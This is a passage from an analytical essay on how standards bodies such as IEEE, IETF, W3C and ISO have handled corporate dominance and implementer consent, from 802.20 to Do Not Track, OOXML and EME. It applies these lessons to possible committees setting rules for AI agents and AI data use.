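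### Qualcomm and the mobile broadband group

The most thorough test of these limits took place at IEEE 802, the committee behind Wi-Fi. In December 2002, IEEE approved a project, 802.20, to write a standard for mobile broadband that would work in vehicles travelling at up to 250 km/h. It would have competed with mobile WiMAX, another IEEE standard, which Intel and Motorola favoured. Qualcomm, a phone chipmaker, proposed a design for 802.20 in late 2005 and merged parts of it with a proposal from the Japanese company Kyocera.

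The group's chair, Jerry Upton, was known as an independent consultant but later disclosed that he consulted for Qualcomm. IT World Canada's *IEEE suspends mobile broadband group over Qualcomm influence* reported that in January 2006 an Intel engineer complained that at least 20 consultants were voting as a bloc in Qualcomm's favour. Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard* gave an estimate that Qualcomm held between two-thirds and three-quarters of the votes. At a 75% threshold, Qualcomm could have blocked any draft and, at the top of that range, passed one alone.

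Three participants appealed against decisions Upton had made as chair. One was Val Oprescu, who later held Motorola's vote in the group. When someone appeals, IEEE 802 appoints a panel of three to hear both sides, and publishes the arguments and the ruling. IEEE 802's *IEEE LMSC Appeal Panel Decision* (2006) records that the panel heard this case on 8 March and gave its decision in April. Motorola said the panel supported many of its claims. Upton then appealed against the decision, and another panel heard that case in December.

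IEEE's Standards Board, which oversees all its working groups, had been looking into the group for months. On 5 May it told participants that their disclosures of affiliation were "materially incomplete" and that the group had become dominated. Steve Mills, the board's chair, repeated the warning in *Update on IEEE 802.20* (2006). On 8 June the board suspended the group until October. Mills's *Status of 802.20* (2006) explained that members had filed appeals since the group began, that three were still pending, and that a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency and possible dominance. If the group carried on, the board might have to undo its decisions.

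Qualcomm said the group had followed IEEE's guidelines. This may have been true, and Allied had made the same defence. Qualcomm also accused Intel and Motorola of stalling the project because they wanted WiMAX to win, which was plausible too. According to Urgent Communications, companies working on mobile WiMAX had sent at most one person each to most of the group's sessions in 2005, and then began sending many more.

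IEEE took both complaints seriously and put members of the 802 executive committee who had no conflict of interest in charge of the group. IEEE 802's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest* (2006) told these overseers to look for anyone trying to force a standard through or deliberately blocking one. A committee on AI agents would need the same instruction, since the developers may want to pass a connection protocol but block a safety rule.

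In September 2006 the board replaced all the group's officers to give it neutral leadership and dissolved its ballot groups, according to Government Technology's *IEEE-SA Adopts Plan to Move 802.20 Broadband Wireless Standard Forward*. It also required every participant to disclose, at each meeting, anyone who had asked or paid them to be there. In a letter, IEEE 802 told members to name their employer, every sponsor, and the company that ultimately controlled each of these through majority ownership. The answers would be made public in the minutes. Members whose contracts required secrecy had to get that requirement waived or lose their vote. If a member made a false statement, colleagues with the same affiliation could also lose their right to take part.

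Disclosure and a neutral chair were not enough. Only 57 of the group's 149 members attended its January 2007 meeting, too few for a quorum (IEEE 802, 2007). Paul Nikolich, who chaired IEEE 802, said that concerns about dominance had continued. On 16 July 2007 the overseers switched the group to one vote per entity and decided for themselves who belonged to which entity. *Voting Members of 802.20*, sent out by the new chair, Arnie Greenspan, lists 16 voters. Qualcomm had one vote, the same as Broadcom or Niigata University.

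The group then voted unanimously to move its draft forward. IEEE credited entity voting with adding momentum, but Greenspan said cooperation had already been improving. The reorganised group had also called for new proposals, and several companies had contributed material to a revised draft. Entity voting may have mattered less than a better draft and a chair both sides could accept.

IEEE used a similar count for the final ballot, which was open to many more people. Each person voted individually, and the overseers then sorted the votes into blocs and counted each bloc as one vote. IEEE 802's *802.20 Sponsor Ballot Procedure* (2007) lists about 50 companies and other organisations, about 15 universities, and a single bloc for all the remaining consultants and independents. If anyone in a bloc voted no and gave a reason, the whole bloc counted as a no. Twenty consultants working for one company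 would therefore have shared at most one vote.

In June 2008, IEEE's review committee recommended the standard by seven votes to none, and the Standards Board approved it by 14 to none, with two abstentions in each vote. That was almost two and a half years after the Intel engineer's complaint, which would be a very long time in AI.

### Who picks the leaders and who has the last vote

The IETF does not count votes, but it limits each employer's influence over the choice of its leaders. A nominating committee chooses the steering group, which appoints the chairs of working groups. The IETF draws the committee's ten voting members at random from volunteers and allows no more than two from the same employer. A company that puts forward a hundred volunteers is very likely to get two seats, but cannot get more.

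The cap protects the IETF's leadership from a large employer's influence for a year at a time, but it affects any one standard only indirectly, because it does not cover working groups or their chairs. After 2006, IEEE would not have accepted a chair from Qualcomm for its 802.20 working group until the group had settled down.

Europe limits power at the end of the process, based on nationality. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), which took effect in July 2023, covers standards requested by the European Commission. Only the national standards bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) may now decide whether to accept such a request, start the necessary projects, or adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The European Parliament approved the change by 626 votes to 4, according to Parltrack. Agence Europe (2022) reported that the change would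 stop national bodies from outside the area from hindering this work.

The amendment mattered most at ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, where companies, including European branches of foreign firms, are members and vote directly. At CEN and CENELEC, where companies had no vote, the amendment took the vote from the national standards bodies of countries such as Britain, Switzerland and Turkey. CEN-CENELEC (2023) said their technical boards had agreed unanimously on how to apply it.

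The Commission requested the standards for the AI Act, so the rule covers them. Neither an American developer nor the American national body can therefore vote on them. But the rule covers only decisions, not drafting, and it did not change industry's majority on the AI committee. A company can also put pressure on national bodies by joining several of them, which some suspected had happened in ISO's vote on Microsoft's document format.

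### Affiliates, consultants and disputed categories

A company can try to get around entity voting by enrolling its subsidiaries as separate members. In the payments committee, the four developers held 20% of the votes after the switch. If two of them each enrolled a subsidiary, the group would have six of 22 votes, or 27%, and could block the rule again.

IEEE's disclosure rule requires a subsidiary to name its parent, so the overseers can put both in one bloc. But the 802.20 definition of control uses a 50% ownership line. Amazon owns less than half of Anthropic, and Microsoft less than half of OpenAI, so all four would count as separate entities. If Amazon and Microsoft were among the 16 other organisations on the payments committee and sided with the developers they had backed, the bloc would have six of the 20 votes, or 30%, without anyone having concealed anything. A committee on AI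 agents would probably need a lower ownership line, or a rule that counts large investors and the companies they fund together.

Consultants are harder to deal with fairly. The 802.20 overseers put everyone without a clear affiliation into one bloc, which removed any reason to hire many consultants. But the bloc of more than 30 also included people from Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, and from a national water commission. These users of communications networks had their own interests, but they shared one vote with consultants and a retired person. One reasoned objection from any member would have turned the whole bloc's vote into a no. If a committee on AI agents copied this rule, the freelance security researchers who find flaws in agents might all end up in the same bloc.

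Someone also has to decide what counts as an entity. After IEEE approved 802.20, James Gilb, a member of the 802 executive committee, pointed out that its rules did not define the word. Sherman (2008) noted in *Motion to return 802.20 to individual voting rights* that IEEE 802 had written its procedures for individual voting and used entities only as a special case. A small committee made the decisions in 802.20, and it was credible because its members had no stake in the outcome. People with comparable technical knowledge and no stake may be hard to find in AI.

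Interest categories are even easier to dispute. Each standards developer writes its own, although ANSI forbids inventing categories to escape the balance rule. A notice that ANSI published in January 2026 for a standard on repairing medical devices lists the categories as industry, regulators, users and general interest. An independent repair shop presumably counts as industry alongside the manufacturers, even though it competes with their technicians.

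Whether a committee meets ANSI's limits on a single category's share of seats can depend on how the category is defined, as the Agentic AI Foundation's eight-member technical committee shows. If the category is companies that train frontier models, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hold three of the eight seats, or 37.5%, which is over ANSI's limit for a safety standard but well under its limit for other standards. If the category is companies that make AI agents, it also includes Amazon, Microsoft and Block, and the share rises to 75%, which exceeds both limits.

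A large developer can reasonably claim to belong to several categories. Microsoft, for example, makes agents, sells other companies' models, and uses agents in its own offices. The four developers would have 18 voters on the 40-person payments committee, well over a one-third cap. If they persuaded the organisers to count five of those voters as users because those five came from a division that buys agents, only 13 producers would remain and the committee would meet the cap. ANSI's rule that classifies people by their employer's business should prevent this, provided that someone objects. But a consumer group that cannot spare anyone to read the mailing list probably won't check how members are classified.

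### Rules for committees do not bind products

Limiting a company's votes cannot make it build what the committee approves. During IEEE's suspension of its 802.20 group, analyst Michael Thelander told Urgent Communications that the suspension would slow the standard but not the technology, because Qualcomm could spend its research money as it pleased.

The finished standard had few users. Mobile networks around the world moved to LTE, which came from a different partnership of standards bodies. The 802.20 group had returned to normal elections in March 2008 and chosen Mark Klerer as chair. In *Hibernation of 802.20*, which he signed as a senior director at Qualcomm, Klerer proposed ending the group's work because it had no new projects and only five voting members left. IEEE (2008) lists the standard as withdrawn on 7 May 2018.

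IEEE repaired the process, and the company accused of dominating it stayed to the end, but the standard still didn't matter. An agent payment rule passed 16 to 4 would start from a weaker position, because the four companies that voted against it would be the ones whose agents had to obey it.

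## Can a standard work without the companies that must implement it?

People who want AI developers to lead would expect that payment rule to fail. Critics who would keep developers out of the decision think it could work if a government or a big customer backed it. Supporters of equal terms expect a good design to persuade implementers to adopt it. Those who would let developers take part under limits hope that a company will follow a rule it has argued about for a year, even if it lost the vote.

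The web has already tested most of these expectations, on browser makers, advertisers and, more recently, AI developers.

### XHTML 2 and the browser makers

HTML is the language of web pages, and W3C published the standard for it in the 1990s. In December 1999 W3C stopped developing HTML and turned to XHTML, a stricter language built on XML, a general format for structured documents. Browsers had always corrected errors in HTML, such as an unclosed tag, as best they could and displayed the page, but XML software has to stop at such an error. W3C went on to write XHTML 2, which was incompatible with existing pages, so a browser would have needed a second way of processing documents to support it.

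Internet Explorer had close to a monopoly at the time, and Microsoft had slowed its development. David Baron (2009), a Mozilla developer, recalled that other W3C groups kept working with the smaller browser makers, hoping to eventually put pressure on Microsoft. He said the XHTML group wanted to build a separate web that people would view with different software, and discouraged browser developers from taking part. Baron was writing from memory, and Mozilla had backed the rival project, but the events of a June 2004 W3C workshop fit his account.

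At the workshop, Opera and Mozilla proposed extending HTML step by step so that people could build applications with it. W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions* gives the vote as 8 in favour and 14 against. Ian Hickson, then at Opera, wrote that all the browser makers present supported some version of the idea, but that the other members easily outnumbered them. He heard sustained applause only once that day, when someone suggested dropping HTML and Internet Explorer 6 from the plans.

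The implementers had lost a fair vote, much as the four AI developers did in the payments committee. Within days, Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up WHATWG to continue developing HTML without W3C. By October 2006 no major browser had implemented XHTML 2, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly.

That month Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor and W3C's director, admitted that the attempt to move everyone to XML had not worked. *Reinventing HTML* quotes his blog post, which explained that people who wrote web pages had not switched "largely because the browsers didn't complain". Browser makers could hold back the new standard without campaigning against it, because as long as their browsers displayed the old pages, people had no reason to rewrite them.

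W3C started a new HTML group in March 2007 and invited browser makers to join. ERCIM News' *Developers and Browser Vendors to Shape HTML Future* reported that Berners-Lee wanted commitments from browser makers this time. The group started from WHATWG's draft. W3C also kept the XHTML 2 group going, but let its charter expire at the end of 2009 (W3C, 2009).

However, the biggest implementer did not decide the outcome. XHTML 2 failed because no major browser maker wanted it, but HTML5 got through its early years with the support of a few companies with small market shares. Microsoft, whose browser most people used, was not among WHATWG's founders. Apple, Mozilla and Opera could add features to HTML without breaking old pages, so web developers could use a new feature where it worked and lose little elsewhere. As these companies' browsers gained users, Microsoft had more reason to follow, and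 Internet Explorer 9 supported much of the new HTML in 2011.

### How HTML ended up with the browser makers

W3C and WHATWG later disagreed again. WHATWG wanted a text its editors could update at any time, while W3C wanted numbered versions. W3C finished HTML5 in 2014 and kept publishing its own editions, which left web developers with two slightly different standards.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla strengthened WHATWG in 2017 by giving it a patent policy and a formal governing structure, as WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* describes. All four filed formal objections when W3C tried to advance its own edition of the DOM, the standard for how programs read and change a web page, according to Lifehacker Australia.

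W3C and WHATWG signed an agreement on 28 May 2019 providing that HTML and the DOM "shall be developed principally in the WHATWG" (W3C, 2019). W3C gave up its planned HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1 and got a procedure for raising objections in return.

A W3C group takes an objection first to WHATWG's editors and then to WHATWG's steering group. It can ask W3C's Technical Architecture Group for non-binding advice, and finally go to W3C's director. If the director agrees with the objection, W3C can withhold its endorsement from that draft or publish a companion document. W3C can also publish a different version, but WHATWG can then end the agreement. None of these steps forces a browser maker to change its product.

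W3C defended the deal by arguing, probably correctly, that two competing versions of HTML generally harmed the web community. But its remaining role in the work seems to have faded. W3C's *HTML Working Group* lists the group's charter as expired after its last extension ended in December 2024, and W3C directs readers to WHATWG's text as the current standard.

Contributors who propose a change to WHATWG fill in a form on whether at least two implementers are interested and none opposed. A rule like that would have stopped XHTML 2 at the start. It also means people who don't make browsers can object to a change but cannot block it.

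A dispute in 2025 showed how that can harm them. On 1 August Mason Freed of Google asked whether browsers should drop XSLT, a language for turning XML documents into readable pages. Freed had some good reasons. Browsers supported only version 1.0, although the latest is 3.0, and they ran it with the kind of C++ code that is prone to memory errors, which attackers can exploit. Freed also wrote replacement code that sites could load to keep their pages working. *No, Google Did Not Unilaterally Decide to Kill XSLT* (2025) pointed out that people had already discussed the idea in the early and mid-2010s.

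Saxonica's *Removing XSLT from the browser* (2025) objected that many people would happily run XSLT in browsers if browser makers supported the modern version. Saxonica sells XSLT software, but its objection was reasonable, because browser makers had helped cause the low use that made removal seem unlikely to cause much disruption. Chromium's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* tentatively scheduled warnings to start in October 2025 and test versions of Chrome to disable XSLT from March 2026.

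### Do Not Track

In the Do Not Track dispute, W3C had all the main parties in one group from the start and still got no working standard.

Advertising companies track people from site to site, often with cookies, small files that let a company recognise a returning browser. A browser with Do Not Track switched on adds a line to every request it sends to signal that the user does not want to be tracked. The company that receives the request decides whether to comply. The standard therefore needed browser makers to send the signal, which was easy, and advertisers to obey it, which would cost them money.

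The idea for Do Not Track began in 2007, when privacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission for a downloadable list of tracking domains. It gained momentum in 2010, when the commission's chairman called for an industry-led programme. Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari all offered the signal by April 2011, and Chrome added it in November 2012, according to the technology news site LWN.

W3C's working group first met in September 2011. By March 2014 it had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long, and its mailing list had more than 9,000 messages, but it still had not settled on a definition of "tracking". For *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, Tene and Hughes (2014) interviewed industry, government and civil society participants about what went wrong.

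Suppose someone reads an article about diabetes. Many privacy advocates thought an advertising company should not record the visit at all. The industry wanted to keep the record for other purposes, even if it stopped using it to choose adverts.

They also disagreed about facts. Yahoo's representative argued that a company could separate its records from real people by hashing the identifiers, which means running each one through a formula that turns it into a meaningless string. Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford replied that the data was still personal if anyone could link it back to someone. The same identifier normally produces the same string every time, so a company could still connect the diabetes article to everything else that browser had visited.

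Nobody was sure what would count as consensus. Mayer said that the chairs at first wanted agreement from the companies that tracked people, the browser makers, and the participants who spoke for users. This gave each group a veto. The advertisers lost nothing by using theirs, because no American law required them to honour the signal and they could carry on as before during the talks.

In 2012 Microsoft decided to turn on the Do Not Track signal by default in Internet Explorer, which had more than half of the desktop market. Advertisers had been willing to bargain over a signal that most people would never turn on, but now a promise to obey it would cover a large part of their audience. Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both sides, thought the decision did enormous damage. One participant complained that Microsoft had spent a year agreeing that the signal would be off by default, then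 publicly changed its mind to gain an advantage over Google and others.

Peter Swire, a co-chair, resigned in August 2013, and the Digital Advertising Alliance left in September. In a poll soon afterwards, 20 participants supported disbanding the group and 22 opposed it. Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates, Online Advertisers Want Online Tracking Talks To End* lists both advertising associations and privacy campaigners among those who wanted to stop. Two co-chairs preferred to publish a basic signal first and settle the rest later, but that option lost 18 to 24.

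W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because "adoption has not proceeded", as Jia (2019) told its members. The group's rules for advertisers exist only as a note, which is not a W3C standard. The note, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), describes practices that a website's operator may, but need not, claim to follow.

Mayer noticed that the two sides came closer mainly when something outside W3C threatened them. Privacy advocates made concessions when Microsoft's default put the talks at risk, and advertisers hinted at their own when browser makers planned to restrict tracking on their own initiative. Arvind Narayanan, another researcher who took part, similarly thought the talks could have succeeded only if failure had been worse for the advertising industry than a deal, according to a passage quoted by the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

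W3C should have expected some of this from its experience with the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard it published in 2002 that let websites describe their privacy policies in a form browsers could compare with users' wishes. Internet Explorer, the only major browser to adopt it, blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable policy. Thousands of sites then got past the block by posting bogus policies, which implemented the standard but defeated its purpose.

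### Global Privacy Control

Publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control in October 2020, without Google or Meta among the founders. It works almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding a line to each request, but this line has a legal meaning. California's privacy act gave residents the right to stop companies selling their personal data, and the state's regulations required companies to treat a browser signal as a request to stop. The founders did not need advertisers to agree on what "tracking" was, because the legislature had already defined what counted as a sale of personal data.

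*Do Not Track*, a wiki page from the American online identity group IDESG, notes under July 2021 that businesses must support the signal. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. Colorado began requiring companies to honour it in July 2024, and by the start of 2026 about a dozen states had similar rules.

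Chrome and Safari did not offer the signal as a built-in setting, so their users needed an extension to send it. In 2025 California passed a law that requires browsers to include such a setting from 1 January 2027. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that also covered mobile operating systems, which the new law leaves out. Companies can still bargain over the terms of a mandatory rule, but they have to do it with legislators.

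The IDESG page blames commercial interests at W3C for blocking Do Not Track. But I think a W3C group without advertisers would have finished a definition sooner, and advertisers could then have ignored it. A law can be too weak to prevent that. California passed one in 2013 that required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, and many disclosed that they did not respond.

Global Privacy Control also does less than privacy groups had wanted from Do Not Track. A company that receives the signal has to stop selling or sharing the person's data, but can generally go on recording what that person does on its own site. It may also ignore the signal from people in states that don't legally require companies to honor it.

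### AI Preferences

Publishers now want AI developers to obey a signal too. The IETF's AI Preferences group is more like the Do Not Track group than the founders of Global Privacy Control, because the people who would send the signal are writing it with the companies that would have to obey it. *AI Preferences*, the minutes of an early meeting, mentions content holders and AI builders among the participants. Paul Keller of Open Future, a think tank, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla edit the main draft. Gary Illyes of Google has written a related draft on good practice for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages.

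The IETF chartered its AI Preferences group on 7 January 2025 and gave it until August 2025 to finish two documents, a vocabulary of preferences and a method for attaching them to web pages. The vocabulary failed its last call, the stage at which a chair asks whether a group is ready to send a document on. According to an IETF summary of a later session, the group was "back to square one". In September 2025 the deadline for both documents moved to August 2026, according to the history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

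The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) describes some progress by the group at a three-day meeting. Some participants wanted the AI training preference to cover only models that generate text, images or other content. Others objected that a developer could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate content. Participants generally preferred a broad definition that covers using a page to produce or refine any AI model. This closes the loophole, but a publisher who refuses AI training might then also be refusing to let its pages train a spam filter.

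A publisher should also be able to refuse training and still appear in search results, so the group had to define search. Participants broadly agreed that search meant links and excerpts, not AI-written summaries. They disagreed about how far a search engine could train its ranking software on the publisher's pages.

The hardest question was about AI input, which means fetching a page to answer a user's question without training a model on it. A recipe site might refuse to let a developer train on its recipes, but an assistant could still read one and give the user the instructions, so the user would never visit the site. Publishers said this was already replacing search traffic and assistants sometimes merged several recipes into a bad one. Another participant countered that controlling what people do with published information would go against the basic bargain of the open web. The group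 agreed only to work on proposals.

The editors added the new text on training and search to the draft (Keller and Thomson, 2026) but marked it as lacking final consensus. According to the draft, none of its contents reflect the group's consensus. In July the IETF listed the other draft, on attaching preferences to pages, as expired. In October, two months after the deadline, Flanagan still described the group's work as under way. AI developers therefore have no finished IETF standard to follow, and a finished one would still be voluntary.

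AI developers are not solely responsible for the delay. Some of the most difficult arguments in April concerned libraries, universities and web archives, which worried that a publisher's preference might deter them from work that the law allows. But the delay does developers little harm, because their crawlers can keep collecting pages in the meantime.

### Really Simple Licensing

Publishers and their allies also wrote their own standard, Really Simple Licensing (RSL). It launched in September 2025 with backing from Reddit, Quora and Yahoo, according to TechCrunch's *RSS co-creator launches new protocol for AI data licensing* (2025). Eckart Walther, one of RSL's founders, helped create RSS, the format many news sites and podcasts use to announce new material.

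With RSL, a site owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, which crawlers could read automatically. The recipe site could let search engines index its pages for free, charge for AI training, and charge again when an assistant uses a recipe in an answer. A non-profit, the RSL Collective, aims to negotiate for many publishers together, so a small site would not need its own lawyers to make a deal with each developer.

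RSL 1.0 came out on 10 December 2025, three months after the launch. RSL Collective (2025) claimed more than 1,500 endorsements, including the Associated Press, the Guardian and Stack Overflow. The standard has a category for AI input, the subject on which the IETF group was still stuck four months later. RSL could move faster partly because the companies that would have to pay were not there to object. But no frontier developer had publicly committed to honouring the standard when version 1.0 came out, and the endorsements did not make up for that.

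Developers honour some signals that they created themselves. OpenAI and Google, for example, each publish a name that a site can list in robots.txt to keep its pages out of model training. A site owner has to find and list each company's names, and the company decides what each one covers. In written evidence to the UK Parliament, the RSL Collective complained that sites that use robots.txt to refuse AI summaries in search results can disappear from ordinary search too. The complaint is stronger for summaries than for training, because Google has had a separate name for training since 2023.

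Publishers' control over their pages gives RSL's backers another source of power. Companies such as Cloudflare, which carry traffic for many websites, can block a crawler before it reaches a site. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers. If its customers let in only crawlers whose owners accept their terms, a developer would have to pay, go without the content, or disguise its crawler. Web Bot Auth, the IETF's work on signed requests, would make it easier to let in honest crawlers and treat the rest with suspicion.

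Blocking is much less effective against Google, because a publisher that blocks its search crawler loses readers. Blocking works better for large publishers, because a developer can more easily do without one recipe site than without Reddit. Reddit sold Google and OpenAI access to its discussions in 2024, before RSL existed, because no other site has the same material.

European law may matter more than blocking, and it gives the IETF group an advantage over RSL. The EU lets developers mine web pages for data unless the rightsholder has objected in a suitable way, such as through a machine-readable signal. In the EU's code of practice, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, developers promise to follow robots.txt, including later versions that the IETF shows to be workable for both AI providers and publishers. They also promise to follow other signals that a recognised international or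 European standards body has adopted, or that rightsholders use widely and that have been agreed on through an inclusive EU process involving AI providers. A finished IETF vocabulary that sites attach through robots.txt would have a good chance of qualifying. The publishers wrote RSL quickly by leaving out AI developers, but they would probably have to bring them into the discussion before the code covered it.

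### What can replace an implementer's consent

Law has the best record as a substitute for the companies' support, but only under certain conditions. Global Privacy Control worked because a statute gave the signal legal meaning and an official could sue companies that ignored it. A lawmaker could do the same for the agent payment rule by making developers liable for any purchase above $50 that the user had not approved. Developers could then follow the committee's standard to avoid liability, which would give the four that voted against it a reason to adopt it.

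Large customers can also provide the pressure. American federal agencies have to buy technology that disabled people can use, and since 2018 they have tested it against a W3C accessibility standard. Suppliers seeking government contracts have to show how well they meet it. But purchasing rules fail when buyers do not want the result. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy networking products that supported OSI, a family of protocols from ISO and its partners. Agencies bought products that met the rule but mostly kept using the internet's protocols, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. A bank that buys agents for its own staff has more reason to enforce the payment rule, because it would lose money if it accepted an agent that ignored it.

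Organizations that control access to a service can enforce a standard without a law or a contract with the developer. Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks wrote a security standard for businesses that handle card numbers, and a shop that won't follow it risks losing the ability to take cards. Banks could do the same with AI agents by declining any payment above the limit that arrives without proof of the customer's approval. Even if the four developers voted against the rule, their agents' purchases above the limit would fail without that proof.

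Websites posted bogus privacy policies for Internet Explorer, and such a check could be faked in much the same way if the agent's own software reported the customer's approval. A careless developer could have it report approval every time. The bank would therefore need to ask the customer directly, for example through its own app. Similarly, when an agent connects through MCP, the server's owner could refuse to delete a record until the user confirmed the deletion on the owner's website.

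A standard can also start with implementers that disagree with the largest company, as WHATWG's did when Microsoft stayed out. A small developer could adopt the payment rule first and advertise that it had. This would work for a rule that one developer can follow alone, such as an approval step, but not for a protocol between two companies' agents. It also depends on customers caring enough to switch.

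Where none of these applies, developers can ignore a standard as easily as they skipped the IETF's agent session in July. A publisher controls its pages and a bank controls its payments, but no third party controls the conversation between an agent and its user. If a committee wrote a rule on how long a developer may keep those conversations, or on when an agent must admit that it is unsure, no bank or website could enforce it by refusing the agent entry. Enforcement would require a law, or customers big enough to write the rule into their contracts and able to check compliance.

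## Does a seat at the table turn into control?

Critics of large companies in standards work usually worry more about a company writing a standard than about one ignoring it. Attendance lists are poor evidence of control. A company can send many people and still lose the argument, or send two whose design wins because it is the best one proposed.

A better test of control is whether the outcome would have been different without the company. If the committee would have adopted much the same text anyway, the company did not control the result. If the outcome would have changed, the company's power may have come from its seat, through votes, drafting, chairing and the time to persuade other members. It may also have come from market share, which a company keeps even if the committee expels it. Entity voting, which IEEE used to end Qualcomm's dominance of its 802.20 group, affects only the power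 that comes from the seat, as do caps and disclosure.

### Microsoft's document format at ISO

ISO already had a standard for office documents, the Open Document Format (ODF), when Microsoft asked it to approve Office Open XML (OOXML), the new file format for Microsoft Office. Google (2007), which supported ODF, pointed out that participating members had approved ODF by 23 votes to 0. Microsoft could sell Office without ISO approval of OOXML, but it needed that approval to satisfy some governments that were beginning to insist on open standards for their records.

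Ecma International, an industry standards body, approved OOXML in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC for a fast-track vote the next month, according to eWeek's *Questions Swirl Around Open XML Approval*. National bodies had five months to review the draft, which was about 6,000 pages long. Their first ballot missed both approval thresholds, according to ISO's announcement, reprinted in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). ISO (2008) reported that the second ballot met both.

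| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members voting in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All national votes cast against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

Between the ballots, Ecma had to answer 3,500 comments. Redmond Channel Partner's *OOXML Approved but Battle With ODF Begins* (2008) reports that these were reduced to just over 1,000. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 and settled most of the proposed changes in one written ballot, without discussing them. The national bodies then had until 29 March to change their votes.

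Sweden is the clearest case of recruitment. More than twenty companies, most of them Microsoft business partners, joined the Swedish committee just before it voted in August 2007, and the committee approved OOXML. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support in return for joining, an offer the company called a mistake. The Swedish Standards Institute annulled the vote, but only because one company had voted more than once. Its rules did not forbid joining at the last minute in order to vote, just as the fire association's rules had not forbidden the steel companies' recruiting. The institute had no time for another vote, so Sweden abstained.

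The Swedish recruits would not have changed the result. OOXML won 17 of 32 votes (53%) in the first ballot, and Sweden's yes would have made it 18 of 33 (55%). Eleven countries had also become participating members in the months before that ballot, raising the total from 30 to 41. OOXML lost even though most of these new members voted yes.

In the second ballot, 24 participating members voted in favour, 8 voted against and 9 abstained, according to BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval*. OOXML needed 22 of the 32 votes cast. It would have failed if three of the 24 supporters had voted no, or if nine of them had abstained instead.

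To show that Microsoft controlled the result, its critics would therefore have to identify three countries that would have voted no without its pressure. Norway is the best candidate. According to eWeek, the chairman of the Norwegian committee that had evaluated OOXML asked ISO to suspend the country's yes vote until the government had investigated why it had changed. Effi (2008), a Finnish digital rights group, relayed a wider accusation that Microsoft had packed committees in several countries and that ministers had intervened. Microsoft said votes had changed because experts had greatly improved the text. Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that moved from no to yes, and all three had long-established committees, so last-minute recruits alone do not explain the swing.

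Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of the Open XML standard, but the appeals failed to win enough support from the technical boards of ISO and IEC, according to an ISO announcement reprinted in Thomasnet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*.

Microsoft probably shaped this result. A 6,000-page draft that had just failed both tests would have had little chance of being revived without a sponsor able to lobby dozens of national bodies at once. But IBM and Google, which backed ODF, lobbied too, and nobody has shown that pressure alone changed three votes.

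The later history of the format has more to do with market share. National bodies did win one substantial change by moving features that existed only to reproduce old Office files into a separate "transitional" version and leaving a cleaner "strict" version for new documents. Office 2010 could read strict files but still saved transitional ones. Alex Brown, who had run the Geneva meeting, complained publicly that Microsoft was failing to follow the standard as approved. Most people who exchanged documents used Office, so the version it saved mattered most.

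### Copy protection at W3C

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) lets a web page play copy-protected video without a plug-in such as Flash. To play an encrypted film, a decryption module inside the browser produces a licence request, which the page passes to the film service's licence server. The server's reply contains the key, and the page hands it back to the module. The module then decrypts the film, usually without giving the page or the user access to the unprotected video. W3C standardised the messages between the page and the module, but the modules, such as Google's Widevine and Microsoft's PlayReady, remained secret and proprietary.

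Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) in 2012. The next year Tim Berners-Lee, W3C's director, decided that W3C's HTML group could work on copy protection. The American film studios' association later joined W3C. Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved* describes the association and Netflix as the strongest supporters of copy protection.

The main objection was more legal than technical. A 1998 American copyright law makes it illegal to bypass copy protection, even for some purposes that would otherwise be lawful. A researcher who found a security flaw in a decryption module could face a lawsuit for publishing it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed that members promise not to use such laws against people acting lawfully, including security researchers. It modelled the promise on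 W3C's patent policy, under which companies agree not to charge royalties on what they contribute to a standard.

W3C did not adopt the promise. It said that the work went ahead only after "the overwhelming majority of participants rejected the EFF proposal", but EFF argued in its appeal that W3C had never put the question to the whole membership. Both accounts could be true if the people consulted rejected the proposal without a formal vote. EFF also described a much narrower version from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which would have protected only researchers who revealed leaks of private data. By EFF's account, Netflix's representative dismissed this version and W3C's chief executive then effectively ended consideration of it.

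Berners-Lee approved Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) on 6 July 2017. EME was described in the decision as "a better alternative for users than other platforms" on security, privacy and accessibility (quoted in ris, 2017, *Encrypted Media Extensions a W3C Recommendation*). EFF appealed, which forced a member vote. W3C reported that 108 members supported the decision, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

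Of the members that voted for or against EME, 65.5% supported it. That would have fallen just short of ISO's two-thirds threshold and well short of IEEE's 75%, but W3C needed only a simple majority.

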